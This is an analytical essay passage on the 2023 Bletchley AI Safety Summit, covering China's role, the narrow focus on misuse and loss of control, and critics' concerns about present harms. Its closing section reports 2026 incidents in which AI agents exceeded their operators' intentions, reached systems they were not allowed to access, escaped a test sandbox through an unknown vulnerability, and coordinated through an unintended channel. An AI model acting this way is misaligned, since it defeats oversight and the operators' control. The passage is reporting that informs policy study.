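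The next day the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had, after all, attended a top-level ministerial meeting on the Thursday, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). When Reuters asked why he had not appeared at the public events, the ministry referred the question to the British organisers. A British government spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries' participation.

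Both governments' accounts can be true, because Sunak's small meeting took place at the same time as the ministerial sessions, as the UK government had planned in October.

The National (2023) reported that the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN were due at Sunak's first session, on priorities for the next five years, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. His second session, with the companies, produced the statement on model testing. The countries named in that statement do not include China.

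The ministerial sessions, by contrast, were open to all 28 countries. The wording of the chair's summary is also consistent with China attending them. In it, "all countries in attendance" welcomed the scientific report that ministers discussed there, but only "a number of countries" agreed to the testing plan.

Wu therefore most likely attended one or more of the sessions chaired by Donelan, Cleverly and Dowden, and not Sunak's meeting. This is an inference, because the official notes do not list the countries at each session. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* places him at closed-door meetings of "government leaders", and the Reuters headline also refers to leaders. But the ministry's claim was about a ministerial meeting, and Donelan's track consisted of ministerial meetings. Dowden's roundtable and Sunak's first session had almost the same subject, which probably made them easier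 to confuse.

Reuters considered whether Britain had stayed silent because it wanted to present a united front, because Wu was junior to the other participants, or because China had not backed the agreement on testing. The Chinese ministry would not say why China had not backed the agreement, and it is unclear whether Britain ever offered China the chance to do so.

If this reading is right, China took part in Donelan's track on the second day, while Sunak's group reached the testing agreement without it. The companies in Sunak's meeting were American, British and French, so the plan for testing the next models covered no Chinese developer.

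### Donelan's defence of the invitation

Donelan made her fullest case for inviting China in a statement to the Commons on 9 November, available on Parallel Parliament. She said she did not dismiss the "very real concerns and grievances" MPs on both sides might have, but that a government had to do what would keep the British people safe. She argued that there could be no substantive conversation about AI without the leading AI nations, and said China was "currently second in the world".

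She then said sceptics had predicted that China would not come, that it would never sign an agreement, and that if it did sign, it would not agree to continue collaborating in the long term. By her account, China had proved them wrong each time.

No MP who spoke after her attacked the invitation. Greg Clark called it a considerable achievement to get the United States, the EU and China to agree on a text. Stephen Doughty, a Labour MP, asked whether the government was urgently assessing how hostile states were already using AI as a weapon. Donelan replied by discussing misuse in general and did not name a country.

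Four days later, at the Brookings Institution, she said it would be "somewhat naive" to pretend that China was not a global leader in AI. She argued that it would be wrong not to at least try to bring China into the conversation, because the technology does not recognise borders. She said she had been "quite taken aback" by how willing the Chinese were to attend and sign, and by how they engaged at the summit. She recalled standing at the podium with the EU, America and China seated together, a sight she thought "spoke volumes".

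The argument about borders is a good reason for Britain to care about China's conduct, but it does not show whether a summit can change that conduct. If a developer in China released a model that helped criminals to attack hospital computers, British rules for British developers would not protect a British hospital. Sunak had used the same argument in July to explain a meeting of like-minded countries.

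China's second-place ranking is also a reasonable ground for inviting it, though it could still be some way behind the leader. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that Baidu's chatbot lagged behind ChatGPT, sometimes even in Chinese. He still thought it "so important" that Britain had invited China, because China was one of the two main countries developing such models.

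The list of failed predictions is less convincing because it leaves out Truss's. She had predicted that China would not keep its word, not that it would stay away or refuse to sign, and nobody could have tested her prediction within a week. The non-binding Declaration also contained little for China to break. This weakens Truss's objection, but it also makes China's signature less of an achievement than Donelan suggested.

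Donelan did not tell MPs how she would answer the complaint about state control. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China was doing cutting-edge work on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, "somewhat counter to the values" in the international agreements it signs. China's signature at Bletchley did not change this, but the summit was about frontier models, and leaving China out would not have reduced its surveillance.

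Donelan's remarks at Brookings were also somewhat inconsistent. She told her American audience that Britain and the United States had "a responsibility to compete with China" to defend democracy and freedom, and that this was why the summit had been so important. A few sentences later, she celebrated China's place in the new partnership.

In Henshall's article, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that rivals can cooperate on a narrow subject. His example was the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which Washington and Moscow supported when their relations were bad. Drexel was more doubtful. American diplomats had complained to him that China treated even shared problems such as climate change as part of its contest with the United States. Trager's example sets a high standard for Bletchley, because the treaty relies on IAEA inspectors and Sunak had told MPs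 that no similar body was in prospect for AI.

### China's cooperation after Bletchley

When Donelan spoke in the Commons, the evidence for long-term cooperation was that China had welcomed the scientific report and resolved with the other countries to meet again, but China's conduct since then has been mixed.

The next summit was in Seoul in May 2024. Donelan co-chaired the ministers' session with her South Korean counterpart, Lee Jong-ho, according to the UK government's programme. China took part in that session but was not among the 27 countries that signed the ministers' closing statement with the EU. This first test of her claim therefore supported it only in part.

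The roles were reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and Britain, by then under a Labour government, refused, as did the United States. A country can clearly decline to sign one statement without leaving the process, and if China's decision in Seoul is evidence of weak commitment, so is Britain's in Paris. Chinese research institutions also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association that month as a counterpart to the safety institutes abroad. It gave foreign researchers a point of contact, but it is a network of existing bodies, not a single state testing institute like Britain's.

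Labour kept up contact with Beijing. Singer (2024), at the Carnegie Endowment, argued for narrow cooperation with China on AI safety as David Lammy, the new Foreign Secretary, left for a two-day visit there. MLex later reported talks between British and Chinese officials, including some from Donelan's old department. They agreed to "maintain communication on global AI governance", which commits neither side to much.

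In 2026 China launched WAICO, an international AI organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, at its annual AI conference, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. None of the 29 founding signatories was a major Western democracy. Asia Society considers WAICO a project to build infrastructure and skills, aimed at poorer countries. Xi Jinping gave the conference's keynote speech and again promoted open source and AI as a public good. Wu had asked for much the same at Bletchley, so China seems to have stuck to its own agenda more closely than to Britain's.

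China has also kept talking to the United States. Donald Trump paid a state visit to Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with helping the two countries approach AI more pragmatically. Fudan is a Chinese state university and had reason to be positive about the visit.

China has continued to take part in international discussions of AI, as Donelan said it would. She had presented this as a result of the summit, but China has since pursued much of its cooperation through its own organisation and direct talks with the United States, neither of which depends on an invitation from Britain.

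## The focus on misuse and loss of control, and whether it was too narrow

The Bletchley summit covered a deliberately short list of dangers. The UK government published the scope on 25 September 2023, five weeks beforehand.

The UK government wrote that AI safety had no universally agreed definition, but was best thought of as preventing and mitigating harm from AI. The harm could be deliberate or accidental, physical, psychological or economic, and could affect one person or the whole world. For the summit, the government focused on the small set of harms most likely to arise at the frontier of AI, and chose two categories, misuse (including biological attacks, cyber attacks and interference with critical systems) and loss of control.

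The focus on misuse and loss of control left out misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation. The government said it did not mean to minimise these risks, but thought existing processes could best deal with them. Internationally, it pointed to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Domestically, it pointed to its March 2023 white paper, which gave existing regulators a common set of principles for AI.

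Donelan's reason for focusing the summit on frontier models was that nobody else was doing the same. A week beforehand, she told a technology audience that this focus made the summit different from anything before it, according to City A.M.'s *AI summit could happen twice a year*. At the Brookings Institution, she said that none of the other international work had "focused exclusively on the frontier", and called this "the missing piece of the puzzle".

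This is a good reason to hold a summit on frontier models, but it does not explain why the summit should concentrate on only two of the risks those models create. The government had acknowledged that societal risks arise "both at the frontier and not". Biased advice from a leading chatbot is a societal harm from a frontier model, and by Donelan's reasoning the other forums were not covering it either. To leave such harms out, the government also had to assume that those forums and its own regulators were coping with them.

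Michael Frank's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the main forums (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership). They included China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The United Nations, which Donelan also mentioned, was open to them.

### How Donelan's description changed

Before the summit, Donelan told Politico that it would be "exclusively" about the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, so it would not be the forum for broader conversations. Helen Beetham, a critic of the summit, quoted the passage on her blog and mocked Donelan for telling people what they must not talk about. Only the word "exclusively" is directly attributed to Donelan in that passage, so the rest may be Politico's interpretation.

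Politico described frontier AI as systems that exceed the leading models of the day, but the government's definition also included models that match them, such as GPT-4. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, complained that the summit was largely about "models that don't exist yet" (PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*). His complaint fits Politico's definition better than the government's.

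In late September, The Independent reported that the summit would look at misuse and loss of control. A month later, Donelan's department added societal harms to these risks in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and Donelan gave several versions of the longer list.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Risks named |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | UK government, published scope | Misuse; loss of control |
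| Late October | UK government, press release | Misuse; loss of control; societal harms |
| 30 October | Donelan, AI Fringe speech | Public safety and national security; misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes; global inequalities |
| 1 November | Donelan, opening speech | Global safety and security; unpredictable advances; loss of control; integration into society |
| 9 November | Parallel Parliament, Commons statement | "Three pillars of risk", of which she named misuse |
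| 13 November | Brookings Institution, interview | Loss of control; misuse; societal harms |

Donelan used the word "exclusively" again at Brookings, in the same answer in which she listed disinformation, bias and threats to elections among the risks the summit had covered. The two statements are consistent, because "exclusively" restricted the kind of model, not the kind of harm. But her list was broader than the published scope, which still gave misuse and loss of control as the two areas of focus when the government last updated it on 31 October, the day after her AI Fringe speech.

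Birtwhistle thought feedback had led the government to widen the summit's agenda. He told PoliticsHome that the original proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity", and that the government had since extended it to misinformation on a scale that might damage democratic institutions. If he was right, the critics had got part of what they wanted before the summit opened. Donelan described the wider agenda accurately but didn't mention that it had changed.

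### What the roundtables concluded

According to the UK government's published notes on the first day's roundtables, participants in the misuse session thought GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. They were more worried about later models, which would very likely be more capable and easier to obtain. Companies had begun to add safeguards, but the participants wanted governments to act as well, especially on testing. Clifford similarly told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week later that the risk from then-current models was relatively low.

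The discussion of misuse was itself limited. Frank observed in the CSIS analysis that the talk of cybersecurity seemed to cover only non-state actors, while many people in Washington worried most about China. Britain wanted to rise above that rivalry by inviting China, he wrote, so an argument between rivals would have been out of place. China's invitation may therefore have narrowed the agenda.

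Participants in the session on loss of control judged that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and could do little in the real world. Future models would probably improve in all these respects. The participants saw no existential risk to humanity from current models. They did not know whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially escape human control, but they thought the evidence was too weak to rule out an existential threat from future models.

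They then said that further restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable so that people could enjoy the existing benefits while researchers worked on safety. This idea does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration, and the group did not recommend it outright. Such measures would depend on governments being able to stop bad actors from getting round them. A pause makes sense, even for systems that are easy to control, if capabilities could improve faster than the means of controlling them.

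The published scope had left AI's integration into society mostly to others, but the session on that subject produced the strongest language about existing models. Its participants concluded that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They used "existential" more loosely than the group on loss of control did, since they meant a threat to institutions and rights, not to human survival.

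Their proposals were more ordinary. They wanted governments to clarify how existing privacy, liability and intellectual property rules applied to AI, and use public procurement to influence how people evaluate it. They wanted testers to measure social effects continuously and in real settings. They also suggested putting citizens, including young people, on government advisory boards. Much of this could have started without waiting for research on future models.

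One of the Taskforce's demonstrations was about bias. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a model gave less ambitious advice when researchers gave it cues that the person asking was working class. He cited this to rebut reports that the summit had excluded bias, and he was right that it had not.

### The critics' reasons

On the first day, 12 of the invited civil society organisations and experts issued a joint statement, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). The Center is an American digital rights group. The signatories included Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the session on integration into society.

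They pointed to software that sets workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric systems in migration and schools. They wrote that there was already a decade of evidence of harm from such systems and substantial expertise on how to deal with it. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws and pass new ones on independent testing, redress and liability. They argued that a society without the institutions to handle today's problems would be "underprepared for the problems of tomorrow".

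This last argument is their best because it does not require ranking present harms above future ones. A regulator that can order an independent test of a benefits algorithm, and punish the supplier if the algorithm fails, already has some of the powers it would need over a dangerous frontier model. It would still need specialists to find out whether a model could help make a biological weapon, and the Taskforce existed to provide them.

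The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) introduced the statement as a call to regulate established harms "instead of narrowly focusing on ‘frontier’ models". The signatories themselves contrasted the two less sharply. They asked for regulation of "the full range of risks", and one of them, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, specialises in extreme risks.

In a speech at the American embassy in London that day, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), US vice president Kamala Harris argued that AI safety had to cover threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole. She agreed that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons demanded global action, but asked whether other harms from AI were not also "existential" for the people who suffered them. Her examples were an older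 man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father wrongfully imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

Harris was stretching the word "existential", because something can ruin one person's life without being comparable to human extinction. Her examples don't show that the dangers are equally large, but they do show that restricting "safety" to catastrophes is a choice, and the British government's own broad definition supports her on that point. At least two of her examples would have fallen outside a summit on frontier models however many kinds of harm it covered, because healthcare algorithms and facial recognition are usually narrow systems built for one task.

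Greg Clark was happy with the summit but told the Commons that it was also vital to deal with "the here-and-now risks" of AI already in use, as recorded on Parallel Parliament. A week earlier, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023) had called for the same urgency and unity on near-term challenges as on frontier risks. The government had justified the summit's narrow scope partly by saying that domestic processes would handle the other risks, so its case depended in part on whether they did.

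Clark tested this at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing on 8 November, using the example of a standard under which public bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. The government had proposed the standard in 2021, but it was voluntary and the white paper did not mention it. Clark said it had produced only six reports in over a year. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group told PoliticsHome that public bodies were already exposing people to error and bias "on a massive scale". With so few records, outsiders would have struggled to check her claim.

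Clark contrasted this with a draft American policy that would require federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers within 60 days and report on uses such as asylum decisions and tenant screening. Emran Mian of DSIT accepted that transparency needed more work but denied that Britain was behind. He said the Information Commissioner was already enforcing data protection law against AI developers and users. Donelan told Clark that ministers had to understand the risks before legislating. This argument was more persuasive for future models than for harms that people had studied for ten years.

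Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist at the Brookings Institution who had also signed the joint statement, raised a harm that fitted neither of the summit's categories. At the Brookings event, she recalled opening one of the morning roundtables with remarks about the people who label data and moderate content for AI developers. Much of this work takes place in the Global South, and she compared it to colonial extraction. She expected the number of workers to grow with the demand for data, and wanted regulation to protect them.

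Okolo's example is hard to fit within the summit's scope because the harm comes from making the models. It would exist even if nobody misused the finished system and it worked exactly as intended. The government's notes on the four morning sessions do not mention these workers. Donelan did not address them at Brookings either, though Okolo raised them only on the panel after Donelan's interview.

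### The organisers' replies

Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the division between people worried about present harms and people worried about existential ones had been "massively oversold". He said that the civil society guests did not fit neatly into either group and that AI companies also worked on bias. Clifford rejected the split between long-term and short-term risks because a year was a long time in AI.

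Both men were less sure whether societal harms were part of AI safety. Clifford called biased AI a safety risk, but later said the summit had focused particularly on catastrophic risk. He added that countries still disagreed about how far bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety. Mian called problems with deploying AI "non-safety issues", but when Clark pressed him, he said that safety did include harms happening now.

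Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, said that the computing power behind AI had grown ten-million-fold in ten years and that nobody at the summit knew what the next jump would bring, according to Computer Weekly. He feared that progress would outstrip society's ability to protect itself. His concern is a strong reason to study frontier models early, but it does not require governments to neglect other harms. Britain's national academies asked for action on both in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK’s AI Safety Summit*.

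Sunak gave a weaker answer when a journalist asked whether the summit should have dealt with nearer risks such as job losses. He called AI a "copilot" and said it could help a benefits caseworker do a week's work in an hour (Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak*). He was defending AI rather than the summit's agenda, and a tool that fast might make caseworkers worry about their jobs.

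Miranda Bogen of CDT told the Brookings Institution audience that the invited groups had feared an overly narrow framing but were "pleasantly surprised" that the discussion acknowledged current problems. She still objected that the remedies tended to be technical tests of the models themselves. She cited Duke University research on software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Much of the software's success depended on whether hospital staff understood and accepted it, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. She added that extremely simple models "can wreak havoc on people's lives now", and that few developers checked whether their systems worked worse for some groups than for others.

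### The evidence from 2026

AI has become harder to control, as the summit's participants had expected. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that over the summer AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using digital tools, had repeatedly gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported such incidents.

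All three reasons for confidence in 2023 have weakened. The operators in these incidents set a task and left the agents to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. The agents could also sustain much longer work. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The agents also affected the real world. Some gained access to systems they were not supposed to reach, and some tried to get real people to act for them. One broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, and in another case hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel their operators had not intended.

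Narayan noted that every incident happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Operators had misconfigured some environments, set some impossible tasks, and told some models that they were in a simulation. Those models kept acting as if this were true after they reached the real internet. He said existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. The incidents are therefore far from a threat to humanity's survival, but it is still worrying that leading developers and the government's own testing body did not have enough of these measures in place.

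These incidents are good evidence that loss of control belonged on the agenda in 2023, when the systems were still easy to control. Governments needed time to build expertise, and the institute that now studies these agents grew out of the summit. The British government still prioritises misuse and loss of control. Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving agents.

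But the incidents do not show that other harms deserved less attention. That would require comparing the harms, not just evidence that one danger has grown. The bias that the Taskforce demonstrated at Bletchley was already present in a model in 2023, though Clifford gave no figures for how often it occurred or how many people it affected. It is also hard to notice, because a person who gets less ambitious advice does not see what the model would have told somebody else. Thousands of slightly worse answers may therefore leave no incident for a company to report or a minister to describe to Parliament, whereas an agent breaking into a computer system does.

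The summit lasted only two days, so time spent discussing bias left less for biological weapons. These priorities conflicted much less across government as a whole, because the Information Commissioner's staff could pursue unfair uses of data while the Taskforce tested frontier models. Clark complained that ministers were not doing enough about problems like unfair uses of data.

The two kinds of risk may also become harder to separate. Bogen predicted at the Brookings Institution in 2023 that companies would build the models behind chatbots into agents that act on people's behalf. She said this would lead back to automated decisions, where many of the original worries about AI began. An agent that handles benefit claims could treat some claimants unfairly and also exceed its instructions, and officials would have to deal with both problems in the same system.
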